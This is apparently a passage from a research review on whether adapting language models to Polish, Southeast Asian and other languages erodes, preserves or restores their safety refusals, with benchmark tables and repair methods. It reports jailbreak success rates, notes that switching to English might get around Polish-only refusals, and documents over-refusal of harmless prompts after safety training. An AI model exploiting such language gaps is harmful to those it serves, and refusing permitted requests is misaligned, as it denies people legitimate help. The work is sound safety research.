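### Carrying refusals over, or spreading the damage

If continued pretraining teaches a model to represent Basque requests in the same way as English ones, harmful requests in Basque should start to trigger the refusals it learned in English. But Basque training could also weaken those refusals in English, because changes to the parts of the model that both languages use would affect English too.

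Sarasua and colleagues' Basque model and Huang and colleagues' Chinese models provide some evidence that refusals carry over. In Basque, though, general helpfulness carried over much more completely than refusals did.

An experiment outside language adaptation produced a more extreme version of this gap. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) adapted Llama 3 8B to a new written form, and the model kept its refusals in the original form but often failed to refuse in the new one. Adding refusal examples in the original form reduced failures only from 40.3% to 38.3%, whereas examples in the new form restored most of the refusals. A human language the model saw in pretraining is a milder case, so more refusals may carry over to it.

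There is also evidence that damage spreads across languages. OLMo 2 became less safe in English after training on other languages. This fits the idea of shared machinery but does not prove it, because training on any text changes weights that the model uses for English.

Gemma 3 4B is a counterexample, because harmless tuning in other languages made it comply with more harmful requests in those languages but generally not in English. If refusals depended entirely on mechanisms shared across languages, its refusals in English should have weakened too. Some of what a model needs to refuse must therefore be specific to each language, perhaps including how it recognises a harmful request.

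A model can carry refusals over to another language only if it already has them. Oppong and colleagues describe AfriqueQwen, which complied with unsafe requests in English more often than the other models, as a product of continued pretraining without safety tuning. Its failures therefore seem to come from having no refusals to transfer, and mechanisms shared across languages could not have made it refuse in Hausa.

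None of these studies measured a model's refusal direction before and after continued pretraining on a new language. OLMo 2 would be a good first model to test, because its English safety score is already known to fall. Researchers could compare its English and Hausa refusal directions before and after training on Hausa text, and count refusals in both languages. If the English direction did not change and the Hausa one moved towards it, but the model did not refuse more often in Hausa, then better alignment between the two languages would clearly not be enough to increase refusals.

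## Safety results in regional open-weight releases

Developers of regional models usually train on far more text than researchers use in experiments. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured a loss of English safety in OLMo 2 after training on 200 million tokens of raw text. Developers often use between 30 billion and 500 billion tokens to adapt the models that people download for Polish, Thai or Indonesian, and they then add instruction tuning and sometimes preference training.

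A released model's safety score reflects all these steps, so comparing it with the parent's score can help someone choose between the two models but is only weak evidence of continued pretraining's effect.

### PLLuM and its Polish safety data

PLLuM (Polish Large Language Model) is a family of 18 open models from six Polish institutions, with funding from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The paper *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full safety comparison, covering four parent models, two stages of training, and both harmful and harmless prompts.

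The consortium built all its released models by continuing to pretrain base checkpoints of Llama 3.1 (in two sizes), Mistral Nemo and Mixtral 8x7B. It trained them mainly on Polish text, using either a full corpus of about 140 billion tokens or an openly licensed subset of about 30 billion. It also tried extending Llama 3.1's vocabulary from 128,000 to 154,000 tokens, which reduced the average Polish word from 4.27 tokens to 3.30. The extended models did worse on benchmarks, though they had been trained on at most 10 billion tokens of Polish-centred text. None of the released models uses the larger vocabulary.

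The consortium released models from both stages of post-training. The "instruct" models were tuned on 57,940 requests and answers. The "chat" models also had preference training on Polish data. The October 2024 version of this data contained 57,374 pairs of better and worse answers, and about 10,000 of its examples were controversial or sensitive. A team of 33 annotators wrote most of the prompts and adapted others from English collections such as ToxiGen. Only specially trained annotators handled the sensitive prompts.

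The consortium also tried preference training on English data and on a mixture. These models were competitive in safety but wrote less natural Polish, so the consortium used only Polish data for the final models' preference training. This result is more favourable to English safety data than what Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani found across 12 European languages, but Kocoń and colleagues give no figures for it.

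The paper's main safety test used 18,656 harmful prompts, built with ten techniques for getting around a model's refusals, and 9,724 harmless prompts on the same themes. The paper does not state the language of the prompts, but the context suggests Polish. Llama Guard judged the answers to the harmful prompts. The table gives the unsafe-response rate, which the paper calls the attack success rate, and the over-refusal rate, both in per cent.

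| Parent | Unsafe, official chat model | Unsafe, PLLuM instruct | Unsafe, PLLuM chat | Over-refusal, official chat model | Over-refusal, PLLuM instruct | Over-refusal, PLLuM chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 78.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 21.9 | 77.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.3 | 70.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.2 |

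PLLuM's instruct models gave unsafe answers 39 to 59 percentage points more often than the official chat models. But PLLuM started from the base versions, so the gap reflects an absence of safety training rather than its erosion. As with the instruction-tuned Llama-eus, the instruction data had not taught the models to refuse.

The amount of Polish text made no visible difference either. The two Llama models were trained on the smaller corpus and scored 78.6% and 70.7%, while the other two were trained on the full corpus and scored 77.6% and 70.6%. The comparison is rough because the parent models differ, but if the text itself were the main cause, the models trained on over four times as much of it would probably have done worse.

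Preference training then cut the unsafe-response rate to about 1% in all four models. Evidently, a base model can go through extensive continued pretraining and still be trained to refuse harmful requests in the target language. However, the paper's statement that PLLuM models stay below 1.5% is true only of these chat models. The instruct models, which anyone can also download, answered most of the harmful prompts.

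The chat model built on Mixtral refused about 845 of the 9,724 harmless prompts, compared with about 57 for Mixtral's official chat version. Kocoń and colleagues attribute this over-refusal to the stronger safety training. The rate would probably be lower for everyday questions, since the harmless prompts in the test all touch on hazardous subjects.

### How much safer PLLuM is

The test may overstate PLLuM's safety because the same consortium produced both the safety training and the evaluation. The consortium credits the low attack success rates to extensive adversarial training, but a new kind of attack might succeed more than 1% of the time.

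A smaller evaluation in the same paper shows much less difference. A judge model compared each answer with a reference answer. The official Llama 3.1 8B chat model and its PLLuM counterpart both matched or beat the reference on safety 94.5% of the time. On a separate measure of whether models avoided harmful content, PLLuM scored 90.7% and Llama 85.2%. Every score on that measure is a multiple of 1/54, which suggests that the test had only 54 prompts and that the two models differed by three answers.

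Two of the official chat models also had little room to improve on plainly worded requests. Kocoń and colleagues tested them on a Polish version of Do-Not-Answer, a public set of risky questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of the questions and Mistral Nemo to 2.9%. The models' much higher rates on the main test come from prompts designed as attacks.

On another set of newly generated prompts, Llama 3.1 8B responded unsafely 0.3% of the time in English and 24.3% of the time in Polish. Its refusals had therefore transferred poorly to Polish before anyone adapted it, although some of the gap may come from the prompts, because the researchers built the English and Polish sets separately. Mistral Nemo's unsafe-response rate was slightly higher in English (28.7%) than in Polish (23.2%).

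The safety evaluation gives no English rates for PLLuM itself. This matters more than usual because the chat models started from base checkpoints and had preference training only in Polish. If the refusals they learned in Polish transfer badly to English, a user could get around them by switching to English. This would be the reverse of the usual problem, in which English safety training transfers badly to other languages. The weights are public, so anyone could test this.

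The consortium also built Guard, a filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. On 1,600 prompts from an independent ethics board, Guard was 94% accurate for both neutral and adversarial prompts. But Guard is separate software, so a developer who downloads only the weights has to rely on the model's own refusals.

### SEA-LION and its NVIDIA parents

AI Singapore, a national AI programme, develops the SEA-LION family of models for Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the September 2026 models, which adapt two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, one with 30 billion parameters and the other with 120 billion. Each uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token.

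Continued pretraining used 150 billion tokens for the smaller model and 33.5 billion for the larger. Instruction data in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese, rather than raw web text, had the highest weight in the mixture. The mixture also included code, mathematics, reasoning problems and translation pairs, but no dedicated Filipino data. The team kept NVIDIA's vocabulary, although it splits Tamil, Khmer and Lao text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer does.

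Other Southeast Asian projects have used even more text. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the first training stage of Sailor2 used 450 billion tokens in eight regional languages and English. The previous SEA-LION generation included a Gemma model trained on about 500 billion tokens and a Qwen model trained on about 100 billion.

In post-training, the v4.8 models learned from ordinary instruction data and from a much larger Nemotron model used as a teacher. The model being trained wrote an answer, and the teacher provided its own predictions for each token. The instruction data covered English and the main regional languages in equal shares. The description of the data mentions no safety examples, but the models could have learned some refusal behavior from the teacher.

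The team then merged each model with a finished NVIDIA model, somewhat as Zamir and colleagues had done with Gemma 3. The merge could restore some of NVIDIA's safety training, whatever the earlier steps had done to it, but *SEA-LION-v4.8* does not say in what proportions the models were merged. It is also unclear whether the larger model started from a base checkpoint, because the main text uses the same name for the starting checkpoint and the finished model used in the merge, while the list of training settings names a base version.

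### Recognising unsafe prompts

SEA-LION's safety score comes from AI Singapore's own evaluation suite. *SEA-HELM* (2025) introduced the suite with safety as one of its five parts. The current version uses *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a collection of 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses that native speakers approved, with particular attention to local norms and taboos. The model has to tell safe material from unsafe. The suite adjusts scores for random guessing, so a score of zero should mean the model did no better than chance.

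The score therefore shows whether a model can identify harm, which, as Aziz and colleagues' results suggest, does not guarantee that it will refuse.

The table compares the larger SEA-LION model with Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's finished model. It includes the suite's language understanding scores because a model that can't understand a language will also struggle to detect harmful content in it.

| Language | Safety, Nemotron | Safety, SEA-LION | Understanding, Nemotron | Understanding, SEA-LION |
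|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0.0 | 65.6 | 17.9 | 80.0 |
| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 | 55.2 | 68.7 |
| Burmese | 0.0 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 43.5 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 | 63.4 | 77.9 |

The large gain in Tamil almost certainly reflects better comprehension. Nemotron could hardly do the understanding tasks in Tamil, and adaptation raised its score by 62 points. Both scores also rose in Burmese and Malay, but they changed little in Thai and Vietnamese, where Nemotron was already fairly competent.

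Indonesian is the exception. After adaptation, the model understood the language much better but became six points worse at telling safe from unsafe material, so poor comprehension can't explain the drop. It might be mild erosion of the safety training, but it could also be noise. Each score averages eight runs, but the published table gives no margins of error.

The smaller model had mixed results too. In Filipino and Vietnamese, it beat both NVIDIA models in the comparison, but in Thai it clearly beat only one. The suite doesn't cover English, so these scores don't show whether adaptation affected safety in English. The test also isn't independent, because three of the five people who wrote *SEA-SafeguardBench* also contributed to SEA-LION v4.8.

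### A Thai test of 24 models

*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful requests in Thai, and two judge models decided whether each answer was harmful. The regional models included several versions of Typhoon, from the Thai company SCB 10X, as well as OpenThaiGPT, SeaLLMs and an earlier SEA-LION. The study also tested their general-purpose relatives from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

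Ukarapol and colleagues compared general-purpose models with versions that had gone through continued pretraining for Thai or Southeast Asian languages, and found no consistent effect on the rate of harmful answers. They suspect that the outcome depends on whether developers add safety data and filter out harmful text, though they did not test this. The paper calls the general-purpose models "base" models, but nearly all are official chat versions. A worse score for an adapted model could therefore again mean that it never had the chat version's safety training, rather than that continued pretraining eroded it.

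SeaLLMs v3 7B did especially well, with safety close to that of closed commercial models. *OpenSeal* describes this family's unusual training method, which updates only a small set of neurons associated with the new language. This method might have helped, since it resembles the selective freezing that protected OLMo 2's English safety. The result could equally come from the model's post-training, and Ukarapol and colleagues credit the quality of its training data.

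Thai-specific prompts succeeded more often than general ones on the same models. About half the test covers Thai culture, with categories such as border disputes, social etiquette and the monarchy. The researchers removed the monarchy category from the public version to comply with Thai regulations. A foreign model may answer a Thai-specific prompt because its developers never treated the subject as harmful, in which case translating their English safety data into Thai would not fix the problem.

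The comparison is not entirely fair to Typhoon's competitors. One of the researchers worked at SCB 10X at the time, and about 375 of the prompts (19.2%) came from material the company had already used in Typhoon 2's safety training. A model trained on some of the prompts will probably look safer than it would on new ones. The test also contains no harmless prompts, so over-refusal of the kind PLLuM's chat models showed would raise a model's score.

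*Typhoon 2* (2024) describes a separate safety classifier that labels Thai and English content as harmful or harmless. Like PLLuM's Guard, it can protect a finished product without making the language model more likely to refuse.

### A government-led red-teaming exercise

In late 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries met in person for a red-teaming exercise run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In red-teaming, people deliberately look for prompts that make a model misbehave. The experts tested the regional model SEA-LION v3, along with Claude 3.5, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1 70B, for cultural stereotypes in English and in a regional language (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025).

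Human annotators accepted 1,335 attempts as successful, and 69.4% of these were in regional languages. That share depends on how many prompts people tried in each language and how well they spoke it, so it is not a failure rate. IMDA makes the same point about language skills and treats the figure only as an indication that safeguards may be weaker outside English. The testers played ordinary users, and 86.1% of the successful attempts needed only one prompt, so the bias they found did not depend on elaborate attacks.

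A more basic limitation for studying language adaptation is that the four models tested did not include Gemma 2 9B, the parent of SEA-LION v3. The report also lists the SEA-LION checkpoint under a name ending in "base". If that label is right, the testers used a version without the later instruction and preference training, and any weakness they found would be weak evidence about the finished chat model.

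The effect of that adaptation on language ability is clearer. In *SEA-LION* (2025), the Gemma version's average on regional language tasks rose from 41.5 to 48.7 after continued pretraining. The Llama version also improved in English, from 13.9 to 16.6 on a set of difficult benchmarks. But Hawkins and colleagues found that general ability doesn't reliably predict refusals, so these gains can't replace a safety test.

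### Erosion, absence or improvement

The table classifies the results that compare an adapted model with its parent or the parent's official chat version. It also includes Llama 3.1 8B before adaptation. Lower scores are better for PLLuM and Llama, while higher scores are better for SEA-LION.

| Release | Measure | Comparison model | Adapted model | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
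| PLLuM instruct, four models | Unsafe answers, Polish | 20–32% | 71–79% | Absence | Started from base models and had no preference training |
| PLLuM chat, four models | Unsafe answers, Polish | 20–32% | About 1% | Improved | Polish preference training taught refusals, with more over-refusal |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before adaptation | Unsafe answers | 0.3% in English, 24.3% in Polish | – | Non-transfer | The gap existed before PLLuM |
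| SEA-LION v4.8 120B, Tamil, Burmese and Malay | Recognising harm | 0–21 | 10–66 | Improved | Better comprehension, with no test of refusals |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B, Thai and Vietnamese | Recognising harm | 30–47 | 32–48 | Preserved | Little change |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B, Filipino and Indonesian | Recognising harm | 45–55 | 42–49 | Possible erosion | Small falls, with no margins of error |
| Thai and regional models in *ThaiSafetyBench* | Harmful answers, Thai | Varied | Varied | Mixed | No consistent trend, and different post-training |

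The only possible sign of erosion in these releases is a small fall in recognising harm in two languages. These results are not evidence that continued pretraining is harmless, because later training can hide the damage. If continued pretraining makes a model refuse 10 fewer harmful requests out of 100, and new safety training then makes it refuse 25 more, the release will refuse 15 more than its parent, and comparing the two will not reveal the loss.

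In SEA-LION v4.8, at least four things besides the new text could have affected safety: the starting checkpoint, the instruction data, the teacher and the merge with NVIDIA's model. The SEA-HELM suite used each model's default settings, so the randomness of the answers may also have differed between models. System prompts, the hidden instructions a developer places before the user's message, can affect results too. PLLuM's Guard can insert one with rules of behaviour, so the same weights may refuse more often with the filter than without it.

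Developers keep changing the parent model within a family, so comparing successive versions does not isolate the effect of continued pretraining on safety. A newer version could be safer just because its parent is safer. *SeaLLMs* (2023) lists versions built from Llama 2, then Mistral 7B, then Gemma 7B. SEA-LION has moved from Llama and Gemma to Qwen and now Nemotron.

A better comparison would test one model after every stage. The PLLuM consortium may already have the checkpoints for this. During development, it trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B on the same openly licensed Polish corpus, with the same peak learning rate and batch size. The paper lists the two models but reports no safety results for them. Testing the original chat model and its Polish-trained version on the consortium's 28,380 safety prompts would show how much training on 30 billion tokens of mostly Polish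 text had eroded its refusals. Instruction-tuning both adapted models in the same way would then show whether starting from the chat model still helped.

### Disclosure of multilingual safety work

Regional developers often can't tell how much safety training their parent model had in the target language. Yong and colleagues looked at leading models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers. Of the 24 models with a published report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it. Either way, someone adapting a model can't know whether poor refusals in Thai came from the parent model unless they test the parent themselves.

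Published research fills little of the gap. Among the conference and workshop papers that Yong and colleagues reviewed, 118 safety publications from 2024 covered only English, and 35 covered other languages or several languages. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared in about a tenth as many papers as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions. They also warn that adapting a model to an African language without renewing its safety training may make it less robust. The warning is sensible, but it relies on Upadhayay and Behzadan's Newari experiment, whose published tables lack the controls needed to attribute any loss of safety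 to the new language.

Regional developers vary widely in what they disclose. Kocoń and colleagues describe their safety data, publish results from before and after preference training, and report the increase in over-refusal. *SEA-LION-v4.8* gives detailed training settings and a safety score for each language, but no refusal rate or comparison with English. When *OpenSeal* appeared in February 2026, the previous generation of SEA-LION models was already available to download but had no technical report.

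## Restoring refusals in adapted models

PLLuM's developers used preference training to teach their models to refuse, but this required 33 annotators. Most regional developers have less money and fewer people. Freezing important weights during adaptation or adding the chat vector afterwards costs little, but both methods depend on the parent model's refusals. Researchers have also tried putting safety examples into the pretraining text, training finished models on refusals in several languages, and copying layers from a safer model. They have rarely tested these repairs on models adapted to new languages, and in several cases they did not check whether the repaired model refuses too much.

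### Safety examples in the pretraining text

*Aurora-M* (Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt, now mostly of historical interest. The team continued pretraining StarCoderPlus, a base model for code and English, on 435 billion tokens of English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and code. For the last 58 billion tokens, they mixed in instruction data, including about 5,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The topics came from a US executive order on AI and included cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. GPT-4 drafted the answers, but most were curt refusals, so the team used its own model to expand them and volunteers corrected the results.

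Four team members scored the model's answers to 40 harmful English prompts and their translations into six languages, before and after training on the safety examples. Although most of those examples were in English, answers became safer in all the target languages and in German, which the team had not focused on. The paper reports the scores only in charts. One scorer had also edited the training answers. The test included no harmless prompts, so over-refusal is unknown. Because StarCoderPlus was a base model, the experiment tested teaching refusals during language adaptation rather than preserving them.

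Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built safety into a 1.7-billion-parameter English model from the start. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite harmful ones as educational text. They turned the worst pages into dialogues that end in a refusal, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations where the tag is most likely to come next.

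They then gave this model and an ordinarily pretrained one the same instruction and safety tuning, and trained both on harmless English maths problems. After the maths training, the ordinary model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it answered, had nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's rate had risen only slightly, to about 8%. The paper describes the rates before the maths training as near zero, but a near-fourfold rise implies that the ordinary model started at about 10%. The next table shows the rate after maths training as the team added each ingredient.

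| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags as well | about 8% |

In the second row, filtering alone made the model less safe. This matters to regional developers who hope that filtering toxic pages out of their text is enough. Zamir and colleagues' filtered Chichewa and Māori text did not replace safety training either.

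General test scores did not fall. On 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals, although their introduction mentions a modest increase. But the maths data and the harmful requests were both in English. Training on billions of tokens of Thai would probably change the weights far more than training on a set of school maths problems. Maini and colleagues have released the model, so anyone could continue pretraining it on Thai and count the refusals.

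Continual-learning defences are meant to provide similar robustness without a new pretraining run. *Unforgotten Safety* (December 2025) applied existing methods for reducing catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026) selects fine-tuning examples by how strongly each would change the weights. Neither paper appears to have tested its defence on adaptation to a new language.

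### Preference training in 12 European languages

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of preference training. For a pair of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, the loss is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The preferred answer is *y_w* and the rejected one is *y_l*. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.44 if training makes a refusal 20 times more likely and the harmful answer 20 times less likely. If every preferred answer in the data is a refusal, a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything.

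Krasnodębska and colleagues built such pairs, which they call RefusEU, in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Each language has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test prompts, all generated by language models. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had deliberately deleted the refusal direction. This deletion removes refusals more selectively and drastically than language adaptation does, and the loss may be easier to reverse because the rest of the model's safety training could still be there.

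The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged separately over the six languages with the most resources (English to Portuguese in the list) and the six with fewer.

| Version | 8B, more resources | 8B, fewer | 70B, more resources | 70B, fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Refusals deleted | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Trained in English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
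| Trained in the six larger languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Trained in all except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained in all 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The 70B results support Krasnodębska and colleagues' conclusion that safety training in English alone is not enough, since the English-trained model still answered 19.8% of harmful Slovenian prompts. But in the 8B model, training in English alone worked better in the smaller languages than training in all 12 languages, and it used a twelfth of the data.

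After English training, the 8B model answered Slovak prompts in Slovak only 23% of the time, down from 74%. An English refusal to a Slovak request still counts as safe, so the training seems to have carried English refusals over to Slovak prompts without changing their language. Even with training in all 12 languages, the share of French prompts answered in French fell from 98% to 22%. The 70B model nearly always replied in the user's language.

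The experiment also suggests how well PLLuM's Polish refusals might work in English. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model only in Polish, its unsafe-response rate fell from 79.0% to 3.4% in Polish and from 74.7% to 12.0% in English. The refusals transferred to English less completely than refusals learned in English transferred to Polish, where the unsafe-response rate was 2.0%.

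Exam scores changed by less than a point on average, but the 70B model did worse on short writing tasks in the smaller languages, such as composing a polite request. A judge model rated how well each reply followed the task, and the average in those languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5 after training in all 12 languages, which was also the safest setup. Some of the low-rated replies may have been refusals, since every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal. Krasnodębska and colleagues report no over-refusal test.

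### Harmless examples in Singlish

An experiment in Singapore suggests that the risk is real. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried to stop SEA-LION v2.1 from producing toxic replies in Singlish, an English creole with words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The model is a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, and it had no explicit safety training.

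One study of SEA-LION inserted posts from a local forum and Singapore subreddits into conversational prompts. For toxic prompts, GPT-4o wrote refusals using a list of offensive Singlish terms, and SEA-LION's original reply served as the rejected answer. For harmless prompts, SEA-LION's own reply served as a good answer, with no rejected answer to pair with it.

DPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, so it could use only the toxic half of the data. Lim and colleagues therefore also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each answer and can use both halves. They tested each method alone and after ordinary fine-tuning on the good answers. Each figure is a percentage of the 12,500 toxic or 12,500 harmless prompts.

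| Version | Toxic replies to toxic prompts | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0 | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| SEA-LION v2.1 | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

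DPO alone made the model refuse over two thirds of harmless prompts. The last row shows that the lack of harmless examples caused this, since KTO also over-refused when trained only on toxic prompts. A developer who tested only toxic prompts would have seen little difference between the last two rows.

The abstract describes a 99% reduction in toxicity, but that number matches the refusal rate. Toxic replies fell by 83%, from 50.5% to 8.7%. At least 8.3% of the final model's replies must count as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because some refusals repeat the offensive words, so the true rate of harmful replies may be lower than 8.7%.

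The repaired model's average on a set of general benchmarks was 2.9% below SEA-LION's. Lim and colleagues did not report scores in Thai, Indonesian or the other languages for which AI Singapore had adapted the model, so the repair's effect on performance in those languages is unknown.

### Layers from an English safety model

A developer can replace some of an adapted model's layers with layers from a safety-tuned model instead of training the adapted model again. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, started from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They tuned separate copies on ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and one more copy on 2,000 English safety examples. They call the merging training-free, though the safety-tuned copy has to be trained first.

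To choose the layers, they measure how far tuning moved each one from the original and convert this to a share of the copy's total change:

$$n_\ell = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \theta_\ell \rVert}, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{n_\ell}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Here θ is the original weights of layer ℓ and ΔW is the change to them. If a layer's share is more than 0.001 higher in the safety copy, the merged model uses the safety copy's layer. If it is more than 0.001 higher in the language copy, the merged model uses the language copy's layer. Otherwise the method averages the two layers. Here is an invented three-layer model.

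| | Safety copy: change | Share | Language copy: change | Share | Merged model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.8% | 0.40 | Language layer |
| Layer 2 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.6% | 0.30 | Safety layer |
| Layer 3 | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.6% | 0.30 | Average |

Language tuning changed layer 2 more than safety tuning did, but the method still picks the safety version of that layer because it contains half of the safety change. A finer variant chooses separately for each attention and feed-forward module. In the real Llama models, safety tuning mainly changed the middle layers, while Korean tuning mainly changed the first and last ones. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili.

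Shin and Hwang tested the models on MultiJail with two judges. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unsafe by Qwen3Guard, which agreed with human labels on 85.5% of a sample, compared with 77.0% for the other judge.

| Model and language | Original | Language-tuned | Safety-tuned in English | Layers swapped | Modules swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 36.1 | 54.8 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
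| Llama, Bengali | 36.6 | 36.9 | 16.6 | 24.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama, Swahili | 14.7 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 13.1 |
| Llama, Telugu | 42.8 | 41.8 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 26.4 |
| Qwen, Korean | 11.0 | 40.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen, Bengali | 17.0 | 20.1 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 15.4 |
| Qwen, Swahili | 27.2 | 27.9 | 31.4 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| Qwen, Telugu | 33.5 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 33.7 | 33.7 |

Swapping worked best in Korean, where ordinary instructions had clearly eroded the refusals. It didn't help Qwen in Swahili, but neither did English safety tuning, so the safety copy had no improvement to transfer. The Swahili figures are also the least reliable. The other judge scored the original Llama at 55.9% instead of 14.7%, and neither judge agreed with the human labels more than 70% of the time.

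The copy given only English safety tuning was, on average, slightly safer than the swapped Llama models and about level with the swapped Qwen ones, which weakens the case for swapping. Swapping is also meant to keep what the model learned from language tuning, but here that was very little. Llama's average on a reading test in the four languages rose from 55.1 to 56.3 with language tuning, while its maths average fell from 51.5 to 48.8. (The paper prints the original reading average as 50.1, but the four scores average 55.1.) With swapped layers, the averages were 56.2 for reading and 50.2 for maths. A fairer test would use a language that the parent hardly knows, because the language-tuned layers would then contain something worth keeping. The main paper has no over-refusal test.

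### Training only the safety pathways

Miao and colleagues, who studied the connections between neurons that support refusal, also developed a repair. They first pick the neurons that contribute most to refusals and discard those that matter just as much for harmless answers. They then link pairs of the remaining neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tend to be active together or if changing one changes the other. Finally, they train only the weights belonging to the English pathway, less than 1% of the model, on harmful English requests paired with refusals and on translations of both the requests and the refusals.

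The table compares this method with training a LoRA adapter, every weight, or the same number of randomly chosen connections. The first five columns of figures are percentage attack success rates on MultiJail, averaged over 12 languages. The last two are percentage refusal rates on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Original | Random | LoRA | All weights | Pathway | XSTest refusals, before | After |
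|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

In Llama, most of the reduction came from the translated refusals, since training even random connections brought the rate down to 9.0%. In Gemma, LoRA did as well as the pathway. The choice of weights made a large difference only in Qwen, where the baseline is uncertain. Another table in the paper, which covers ten of the languages, lists a starting rate of 15.2% for Qwen and the same final rate of 8.3%.

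Over-refusal fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but more than tripled in Qwen, the model for which the method otherwise looks most useful. XSTest was written in English, so it doesn't measure whether the models became too cautious in Bengali or Nepali. Miao and colleagues also found refusals on under 0.6% of multilingual exam questions, but exam questions rarely sound dangerous. General ability held up well, and Llama's multilingual exam score fell from 51.9% to 51.4%.

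The most encouraging result for small languages is that safety training can reduce harmful responses even in a language left out of the training data. In this setting, Gemma's rate of harmful responses on MultiJail fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali and from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. But the models tested were ordinary chat models that already refused most harmful requests in both languages. An adapted base model that never learned to refuse might have no refusal behavior in English for the training to strengthen.

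### Local judgement about harm

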